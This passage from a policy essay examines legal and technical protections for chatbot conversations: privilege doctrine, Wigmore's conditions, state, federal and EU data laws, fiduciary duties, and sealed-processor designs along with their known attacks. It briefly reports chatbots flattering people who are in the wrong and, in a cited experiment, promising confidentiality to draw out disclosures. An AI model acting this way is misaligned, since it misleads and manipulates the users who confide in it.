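Roth and Wexler think courts could protect some conversations with chatbots under existing law. In *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant, an appeals court held that attorney-client privilege can cover a third person whose help is "necessary, or at least highly useful" for the client to consult the lawyer. The court compared the accountant to an interpreter, and said it made no difference whether the lawyer had sent for the interpreter or the client had brought one along. By that reasoning, Judge Rakoff was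 wrong to emphasize who had directed Heppner to use Claude.

A woman charged with theft, whose public defender has ten minutes for her, might use a chatbot to put six months of messages in order and work out which facts matter. The privilege might cover the exchange if she can show that she needed this help to get proper advice, but probably not if she only wanted a second opinion. Some courts are stricter than *Kovel* and ask whether the help was nearly indispensable, so even showing that she needed it might not be enough. Roth and Wexler concede that Heppner might have lost under the right test.

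People with no lawyer can't use this argument, because there is no consultation for the chatbot to assist. They are also the people with most reason to use one. Vyas cites an estimate that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. In 2021 about 42% of the civil cases filed in federal district courts involved someone without a lawyer:

145,970 ÷ 344,567 ≈ 0.42

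For people without lawyers, Vyas recommends work-product protection. The federal rule for civil cases already protects documents that a party prepares, but it gives its strongest protection to the thoughts of "a party's attorney or other representative". Vyas would add the party to that list and count an AI system as a representative. Some judges have moved in this direction without a new rule. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI conversations of a woman representing herself, on the same day Rakoff ruled against Heppner. *AI Discovery After Heppner*, a note by the law firm Bean Kinney, describes two later cases in which courts also protected the litigation strategy of people without lawyers.

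The solution covers only preparation for a lawsuit, so it doesn't protect a tenant who asks about a lease before any dispute. People also have to claim the protection, and few have heard of it. A judge could still keep the conversation from the jury, but by then the other side would have read it and could use it to press for a cheap settlement.

Police with a valid warrant can collect a conversation despite any of these protections. Roth and Wexler report that in June 2026 a federal judge in New York rejected a defendant's attempt to use privilege to block a warrant for his ChatGPT prompts. A privilege can only limit what investigators may read and use once they have the material.

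### Wigmore's four conditions

John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar who wrote the standard treatise on evidence in the early twentieth century, set out four conditions for a privilege. All four have to hold:

1. The people speaking expect that nobody will disclose what they say.
2. Their relationship can't work properly without that secrecy.
3. The community thinks the relationship deserves active support.
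4. Disclosure would do more harm to the relationship than good to the court's decision.

Canadian courts apply these conditions case by case. In *R. v. Gruenke* (1991), Canada's Supreme Court let a jury hear what a woman had told her pastor and a church counsellor about a killing. The conversations failed the first condition because she had not expected them to be kept secret.

| Condition | Priest in confession | Therapist | General chatbot |
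|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of secrecy | yes, absolute | yes, with known exceptions | mixed |
| Secrecy essential | yes, by the Church's own rules | probably | not shown |
| Community support | yes, though weaker since the abuse inquiries | yes | divided |
| More harm than good from disclosure | usually, but disputed for child abuse | usually, but not for serious threats | depends on the conversation |

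The priest most clearly meets Wigmore's first two conditions, because a confession that others may hear about is no longer the rite the Church offers. This doesn't prove that people would stop going. Russians kept confessing after Peter the Great's order of 1722, though the law required them to confess. The fourth condition is the most difficult. Shoplifting doesn't justify breaking the seal, but many people think that priests should break it when a child is still living with an abuser.

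For therapists, there is some evidence on the second condition. Patients at the Johns Hopkins clinic stopped disclosing abuse when the law changed, and Edwards's results are consistent with this. *Jaffee* and *Tarasoff* together offer a workable answer to the fourth condition, with secrecy as the rule and an exception for serious danger.

A general chatbot does badly on the first condition because its users differ in how much privacy they expect. People in the survey by Tran and colleagues tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, but most people DuckDuckGo surveyed did not know that courts and police could demand the text. A judge could treat that ignorance as evidence of a real expectation of secrecy or as carelessness.

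The second condition is the main obstacle. More than a billion people use chatbots without any privilege, and many of them discuss their health, marriages and debts. Robbins is right that nobody has shown they need a privilege to talk. In the earlier example, chatbot users look more like the group in which 95 out of 100 would speak anyway. But usage figures can't show what people hold back. A man might describe his drinking, for example, but not mention the night he drove home drunk. OpenAI could test for this by checking whether users became more guarded after the press reported the 2025 order to keep deleted chats, but it has published no such study.

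People also disagree about whether chatbots deserve the community's support as confidants. Chatbots are available at any hour to people who can't afford a therapist, but they also flatter people who are in the wrong. On the last condition, a conversation about grief differs so much from one about stalking a former girlfriend that a single rule for both would be a bad one.

On present evidence, a general chatbot does not meet Wigmore's conditions. A chatbot supervised by a licensed therapist might, or one that a defendant used to prepare for a meeting with her lawyer. In both cases the claim to privilege would rest on a human relationship that the law already protects.

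### Courts' access and companies' use

A privilege governs whether a court may demand the record of a conversation, not whether the company may use it, though arguments over privilege often confuse the two. Vyas explains that lawyers have a separate duty of confidentiality that also applies outside court. It stops a lawyer from telling a journalist about a client's affairs, for example. Daily Journal's *The illusion of the confidant* adds that lawyers may not use what clients tell them against those clients. Chatbot companies have no comparable professional duty.

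| Arrangement | May a court demand the record? | May the listener use it for other purposes? |
|---|---|---|
| Confession, under Church law | no | no |
| Therapy, in US federal courts | usually not | no |
| Mass-market chatbot now | yes | yes, within the company's own terms |
| Chatbot with a privilege only | usually not | yes |
| Chatbot with a purpose limit only | yes | no |

Altman's proposal, as he has described it, would move chatbots to the fourth row. Vyas asks whether a company could still train its models on privileged conversations, and nothing in the idea of a privilege rules that out. A privilege could even add to the company's power. In the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, a chatbot promised confidentiality as one of its techniques for getting people to reveal more, and Robbins expects that companies would advertise a "confidential therapist" if the law let them.

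If the woman who typed that she thought her husband was hiding debts had only a privilege, his lawyer couldn't get the message in a divorce, but a lender's advertisement could still appear beneath the reply. If she had only a purpose limit, she wouldn't see the advertisement, but the lawyer could read her message aloud in court.

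## Laws and technical designs that would limit the companies

A limit on the purposes for which companies can use chatbot conversations would prevent a lender's advertisement from being targeted at a woman because she told a chatbot she suspects her husband of hiding debts. New Jersey's legislature is considering a limit that would cover every kind of chatbot.

### New Jersey's bill and the model behind it

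Bill A5607 would stop chatbot companies from selling chat logs, or from keeping them for more than two years unless another law required it. It would also restrict the use of logs for advertising, training and profiling. A company could use a profile of someone's personality only to do what that person had asked for. According to the bill's official summary, reproduced by Pizarro (2026) in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*, the penalty would be $5,000 per violation. Harmed users could also sue for $5,000 or their actual losses, whichever was greater.

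An Assembly committee passed the bill on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November it was with the Appropriations Committee (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). It still needs the votes of both chambers and the governor's signature. One doubt Pizarro mentions is how far the bill would reach geographically.

The text comes largely from *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model bill by three campaign groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. The model bill would forbid companies to use a chat log to decide whether to show someone an advertisement, which one to show, or how to present it. It defines a chat log to include whatever the user has just typed, so the rule would end OpenAI's practice of matching advertisements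 to conversations. A company could still show everybody the same advertisement.

The model bill counts something as an advertisement only if money or something else of value passes between the company and the brand. Google could therefore argue that it may use people's conversations to promote its own phones. The bill also lets a chatbot use anything the user types to compose its answer. If the chatbot recommended an expensive loan in its own words, and no lender had paid for the recommendation, the advertising rule would not apply.

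Companies would need an adult's consent before training on that person's conversations, and refusing would have to be as easy as agreeing. They could not train on the conversations of anyone they knew, or should have known, was under 18.

The model bill lets companies keep logs for five years. For someone who has one conversation a day, the two limits mean that a company could hold:

five years: 5 × 365 = 1,825 conversations

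two years: 2 × 365 = 730 conversations

New Jersey's limit would change little for Gemini users, since Google already deletes their chats after 18 months by default. It would matter more for ChatGPT users, whose chats stay until they delete them. It could annoy people who want to keep their chats, although they could download copies.

Winters and colleagues also propose barring government bodies from demanding conversations from a company without a wiretap warrant, which in America is harder to get than an ordinary warrant. This rule wouldn't prevent police from searching a phone, and a state law probably couldn't stop a federal court from ordering disclosure in a case like the newspapers' suit against OpenAI.

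The weakest part of these laws is the detection of violations. Prosecutors and users could sue, but a woman who sees an advertisement for a loan can't tell whether her conversation with a chatbot caused it. Marco, the seminary student, had the same trouble proving why his rector voted against him. A regulator with access to the company's systems could find out why the woman was shown the advertisement, so enforcement would depend largely on whether the state paid for investigators.

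The groups have also taken the model to Congress. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*, Representative Valerie Foushee introduced the federal version, H.R. 9619, and legislators in seven states introduced the model in 2026.

### Health data and children's data

In the summer of 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon introduced the *Health and Location Data Protection Act of 2026*. It defines health data to include prompts people type into an AI system, and covers facts a company has inferred as well as those a user has stated. The bill would ban anyone from selling or transferring such data to a data broker, and would ban brokers from passing it on.

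Under the bill, a data broker is a business that sells data it did not collect directly from the people concerned. A chatbot company collects its data directly, so it generally wouldn't count as one. It could still use what someone typed about a miscarriage to choose advertisements on its own service, or sell the conversation to an insurer that wasn't a broker. The bill also makes an exception for people who sign a valid authorization.

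The penalty is unusually large, at up to 15% of the parent company's revenue over the previous year, or $15 billion for a company with revenue of $100 billion. *Warren, Scanlon to Renew Fight To Block Greedy Data Brokers*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, describes the bill as also banning brokers from collecting health data, but the House text bans only selling, sharing and similar transfers. U.S. congressional records show that the Senate version went to the Commerce Committee on 13 July.

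A broader proposal, the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, has got further. It would cover health data that falls outside HIPAA, the 1996 law on medical records held by doctors, hospitals and insurers. According to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), a Senate committee approved it 22–0 on 30 July, and it now awaits a full Senate vote.

This bill would stop companies from collecting or keeping more health information than they reasonably need. They would need written permission to sell it or use it for marketing. The health department would have to write binding rules on how much of it companies may use to train AI. Companies also could not give the information to a government body without a warrant, subpoena or similar demand. Depending on the exceptions, that might prevent a company from volunteering a suicidal user's messages to the police.

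Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act is the proposal closest to canon 984, the Church's rule against using a confession to a penitent's detriment. According to EPIC (2026), it would let companies use a minor's personal data only to respond to that minor or to deal with safety problems. Unlike a ban on advertising, it would also cover uses that nobody had thought of by the time it became law. By August the bill had passed a Senate committee.

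### State laws in force

Utah has regulated mental-health chatbots since 7 May 2025. Suppliers may not sell or share users' identifiable health information and must disclose any advertisement that appears in a conversation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). But most people who talk to a chatbot about their depression use a general one, which the law may not cover.

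Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force since March 2024, applies regardless of the type of product. A business needs consent to collect or share health data beyond what it needs to provide the service a customer has asked for, and customers can sue. The law may be the closest thing in the United States to a working purpose limit on what people tell chatbots about their health, but it doesn't cover what they say about their debts.

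Most of the other activity is recent. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November. Many deal with matters other than data protection, such as reminding users that they are talking to a machine. The data protections range from basic security to bans on selling chat logs, according to *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026).

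State laws could also become narrower or disappear. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 that would block some state AI laws for three years. McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that tech companies have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products, which a narrow definition of "chatbot" can do without drawing attention.

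### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018. A company that collects personal data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The regulation also forbids companies to process data about health, sex life, religion, politics and a few other subjects unless an exception applies, the most important being the person's explicit consent.

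The EU's highest court has read the ban broadly. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian official's declaration of interests, it held that the ban also covers data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly. A man who asks a chatbot what to cook for his husband has disclosed his sexual orientation, even if he didn't mean to. In 2024 the same court ruled that Meta could not use everything it had gathered about people for advertising without a time limit.

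The list of sensitive subjects leaves out debt and marital trouble, as OpenAI's and Meta's own lists do. The woman with the suspicious bank statements would have to rely on the general limit on the purposes for which companies may use data, which is easier to dispute.

Consent is the law's other weakness. People click through requests for it, and they can consent only for themselves. If a user writes that her husband has depression, she is disclosing his health data, and nobody has asked for his consent. A strict reading of the law would make much ordinary use of chatbots unlawful, so regulators have not interpreted it that strictly. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI systems despite the developer's efforts to keep it out.

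National authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. In 2025 Italy's authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to get consent before they combine personal data from their main services with data from their other services. This requirement is one of the few existing rules that resemble the Church's separation of roles.

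| Measure | Main limit | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5607 | advertising, training, profiling, sale, two-year retention | in its second Assembly committee, November 2026 |
| People-First Chatbot Act | similar limits nationwide | introduced in the House, summer 2026 |
| Health and Location Data Protection Act | no transfers of health data to or by brokers | sent to committees in both chambers, summer 2026 |
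| Health Information Privacy Reform Act | only necessary health data; permission for sale and marketing | awaiting a Senate vote since July 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | minors' data only for replies and safety | through a Senate committee by August 2026 |
| Utah's HB 452 | no sale of health data by mental-health chatbots | in force since May 2025 |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | consent for extra uses of health data | in force since March 2024 |
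| EU data protection regulation | purpose limit; special rules for sensitive data | in force since May 2018 |

### A duty of loyalty

American companies may challenge purpose limits as restrictions on free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records in marketing drugs to doctors. Winters and colleagues say they drafted their model law to survive constitutional challenges, but no court has ruled on it.

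In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued that companies which invite people's trust in order to collect their data are "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone whom the law obliges to act in the interest of a person who depends on them. Lawyers are fiduciaries, so they can't defend selling a client's secrets as free speech. Under Balkin's proposal, the companies would owe users confidentiality, care and loyalty. These duties would be lighter than a doctor's, and the companies could still make money from data, including by advertising, but they could not use it to manipulate or betray the people who supplied it.

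Balkin's idea of a duty of loyalty suits chatbots even better than the search engines and social networks he had in mind, because chatbots give advice. The duty would also cover steering users toward particular choices, which limits on the purposes data can be used for mostly don't address. A chatbot company with this duty could not send a worried wife to the lender that bid the most for the referral if it knew that a free debt charity would serve her better.

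Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their best-known objection is that companies would have divided loyalties between users and shareholders. Most large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. If a company makes money by holding people's attention and selling access to it, serving users faithfully would often mean earning less. Doctors also have an interest in fees, but they don't usually make their living from third parties who pay to influence their patients.

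Khan and Pozen thought that courts would resolve the conflict by weakening the duty to users until it forbade only gross betrayals. They also feared that the duty would make very powerful companies look trustworthy and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or banning some kinds of advertising.

Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law even when that costs shareholders money. A factory's directors don't betray its shareholders by complying with pollution limits, and a statutory duty to users would work the same way. This seems legally right, but it doesn't answer the worry about incentives, since a factory's directors can still do the minimum and hope that no inspector comes.

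The objection is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic because both are public benefit corporations. Delaware requires the directors of such companies to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Directors could therefore put users first with less legal risk than at an ordinary corporation. But users could not force them to, because only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the balance.

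The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have tried to make the duty of loyalty harder to weaken. They would combine a general ban on acting against users' best interests with specific rules on matters such as how companies personalize their services and influence people. Courts could apply the specific rules more easily than a duty defined only as "loyalty".

What loyalty requires of a confidant is still unclear. A company could defend flattery as giving users what they want, since people preferred it in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. If companies instead had a duty to serve users' best interests, they, and eventually judges, would have to decide what those interests were, a role closer to a confessor's than many users would like.

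### Keeping less in the first place

Chatbot users can get part of the protection that the Church's ban on recordings gives penitents, and there are several ways to do it.

One technical design lets people use a chatbot without an account. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai removes users' IP addresses before it passes their questions to the companies that run the models. This hides the user much as the screen in a confessional hides the penitent, and it has a similar weakness, because a long message about a marriage may identify the writer even without a name.

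A company can also delete conversations almost at once. OpenAI offers some business customers a contract under which it stores nothing after the reply, and it said that the May 2025 court order to preserve deleted chats did not affect those customers. Ordinary users had no such option, and the delay before OpenAI erased their deleted chats left time for a judge to order the company to keep them.

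The most complete protection is to run the model on one's own device, so that the text never leaves it. Size is the obstacle. A model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and a compressed model needs about half a byte of memory for each:

8 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 4 gigabytes

1 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

A good phone or laptop can run the smaller model. The larger one, about the size of some of the strongest downloadable models, needs a very expensive machine. People who run a model on their own device for privacy therefore get poorer advice. The device may also keep a copy of the conversation that police could find.

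### How a sealed processor works

Confidential computing tries to combine a large model in a data centre with the privacy of one's own device. The conversation goes to a server whose processor keeps it sealed off from everything else on the machine, including the people who run it. Engineers call the sealed area a trusted execution environment. Details vary, but the process is roughly this:

1. The chipmaker puts a secret key into each processor at the factory, and publishes the means to check signatures made with it.
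2. The server loads the chatbot's software into the sealed area. The processor encrypts the memory that the area uses, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software, a long number that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the code.
4. The sealed software creates a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key can unlock it, and the private key never leaves the sealed area.
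5. The processor signs a statement that contains both the fingerprint and the public key. Sending this to the user's app is called remote attestation.
6. The app checks the chipmaker's signature and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved software. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
7. If both succeed, the app locks the user's message with the public key. The operator's other computers carry the message but can't open it.
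8. The model answers inside the sealed area, which locks the reply for the user and then erases its working memory.

The signature has to cover the public key as well as the fingerprint. Otherwise a dishonest operator could forward a genuine fingerprint with its own key and read everything. The public list matters too, because a fingerprint proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless. Outsiders need to read the code, or at least examine the finished program, to check that it doesn't secretly save a copy.

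Several companies run such systems. Moxie Marlinspike, a co-creator of the encrypted messaging app Signal, launched a chatbot called Confer and publishes its code for outsiders to check. Apple has used Private Cloud Compute since 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to process. The company publishes the software for inspection, pays researchers who find flaws, and sends requests through another company's relay so that its own servers don't receive the user's internet address. Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025, at first for a few features on its Pixel phones. Meta uses Private Processing to summarize WhatsApp messages, and says that it can't read Incognito Chat either.

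Most intimate conversations still happen on ordinary servers, where the companies' reviewers can read them.

### Known weaknesses

The seal is weakest against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they fitted a device between a server's processor and its memory, at a cost of less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. An operator with such a key could forge the attestation and pass off an ordinary server as a sealed one. The chipmakers replied that they don't design these products to resist physical attacks. This is a problem here because users need protection from the operator, who often owns the building. Attacking one server is still much harder than searching a database, and attacking servers across a data centre would be difficult to hide from staff.

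Encryption does not hide the size and timing of messages. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot could often use these to tell whether the conversation was about a subject chosen in advance. Companies can add random padding to the messages, though this slows the service somewhat. An outside audit of Google's system found a timing flaw that might, in some conditions, have linked users to their requests. Google considered the risk low.

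Other gaps lie outside the processor. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* notes that text may leave the sealed area for long-term memory, outside tools or human safety review, and that a company could later weaken its own safeguards. The company usually writes the app too, so a bad update could copy a message before encrypting it. But the think tank is right on its main point, that courts generally can't make a company hand over what it can't read. In the newspapers' case, this design would have protected users better than any other safeguard described here.

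A sealed chatbot can still flatter people or recommend a sponsor's loan. Attestation could help with this in a way that was impossible with a confessor. If the fingerprint covered the model and its standing instructions, researchers could test the exact version people were using, and the company could not add an instruction without changing the fingerprint.

The model bill from Winters and colleagues could hinder such products. It would stop chatbots from posing as doctors or lawyers, and it would also ban "any representation that a user's input data or chat log is confidential". That ban would sensibly cover the false promises that Zhan and colleagues tested. Read literally, it might also stop Confer from truthfully telling its customers that their chats are confidential.

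### What nobody can read, nobody can report

A company that can't read conversations can't notice that a man is planning to kill his former girlfriend, or that a child is suicidal. OpenAI could report the stalker in Florida only because it had access to his messages.

Some laws assume that companies can detect signs of harm in users' conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Gluck and Fryc treat detecting and responding to harm as a standard category in chatbot laws. They say the duties often concern self-harm and can include referring the user to a hotline or making an emergency report to the police.

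A chatbot can refer a user to help without anyone outside reading the conversation. A detector can run inside the sealed processor, and the chatbot can then give a hotline number, refuse to help with a method, or urge the user to call someone. This could satisfy a law that requires only a response, but it would not have warned the woman in Florida.

A stricter design would let the sealed software send out an alarm in extreme cases. Because its code would be public, everyone could see what set it off. The trouble is false alarms, as with OpenAI's count of suicidal users. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning serious violence, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others:

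1,200 × 0.9 = 1,080 correct alarms

1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000 false alarms

1,080 ÷ (1,080 + 120,000) ≈ 0.9%

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and reviewers would read the private conversations of about 120,000 harmless people every week. These numbers are invented, but if they were accurate, the detector would have to cut its false alarms by more than 99% for most of its alarms to be real.

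Apple's experience suggests how people might react. In 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known images of child abuse before uploading them, and would alert reviewers only after about 30 matches. Critics objected that governments would demand additions to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022. Matching known images is far easier than deciding whether someone means a threat.

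Users could choose whom a chatbot alerts in an emergency. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring a way for people to name a trusted contact in advance. A sealed chatbot could send that person a short warning without sharing the conversation. This might work well for suicidal adults, who often want help on good days. It would suit a child less well if the parents are the problem, and it would be useless against a man planning a murder.

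A legal compromise would let companies read conversations, but only for certain purposes. Markey's bill does this for minors, and the model bill bans emotional profiling except for user safety. This protection depends on the company's honesty, because the same staff and software could be used for other purposes.

The most practical answer may be to set different rules for children and adults. Companies could scan children's accounts for danger, under a strict purpose limit, and let adults choose a sealed chatbot that responds to danger without reporting it. Some adults planning violence would choose the sealed version, and somebody might die as a result, but those adults can already download a model that sends no reports. Scanning mostly catches people who don't think to hide, such as the Florida stalker, and it would still do so as long as most people kept the scanned version as their default.

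### The Church's safeguards and their nearest equivalents

| Confessional safeguard | Nearest chatbot equivalent | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: the seal of confession | sealed processors | most conversations run on ordinary servers, and police can search the user's phone |
| Purpose limit: no use to the penitent's detriment | EU data law, Washington's health-data law, New Jersey's bill | weak or missing for subjects such as debt, and silent on biased advice |
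| Separation of roles: rectors don't normally hear their students' confessions | the EU's rule on combining data between services | with consent, one company can run the chatbot, the advertising and the safety review |
| Anonymity: the screen | use without an account, relays that hide internet addresses | the text itself can identify the writer |
| No written record: the ban on recording | models on the user's device, immediate deletion | mass-market chatbots save conversations by default, and courts can order companies to keep them |
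| Outside punishment: Rome judges a breach of the seal | regulators' fines and users' lawsuits | users rarely learn of a misuse, so they have nothing to report |
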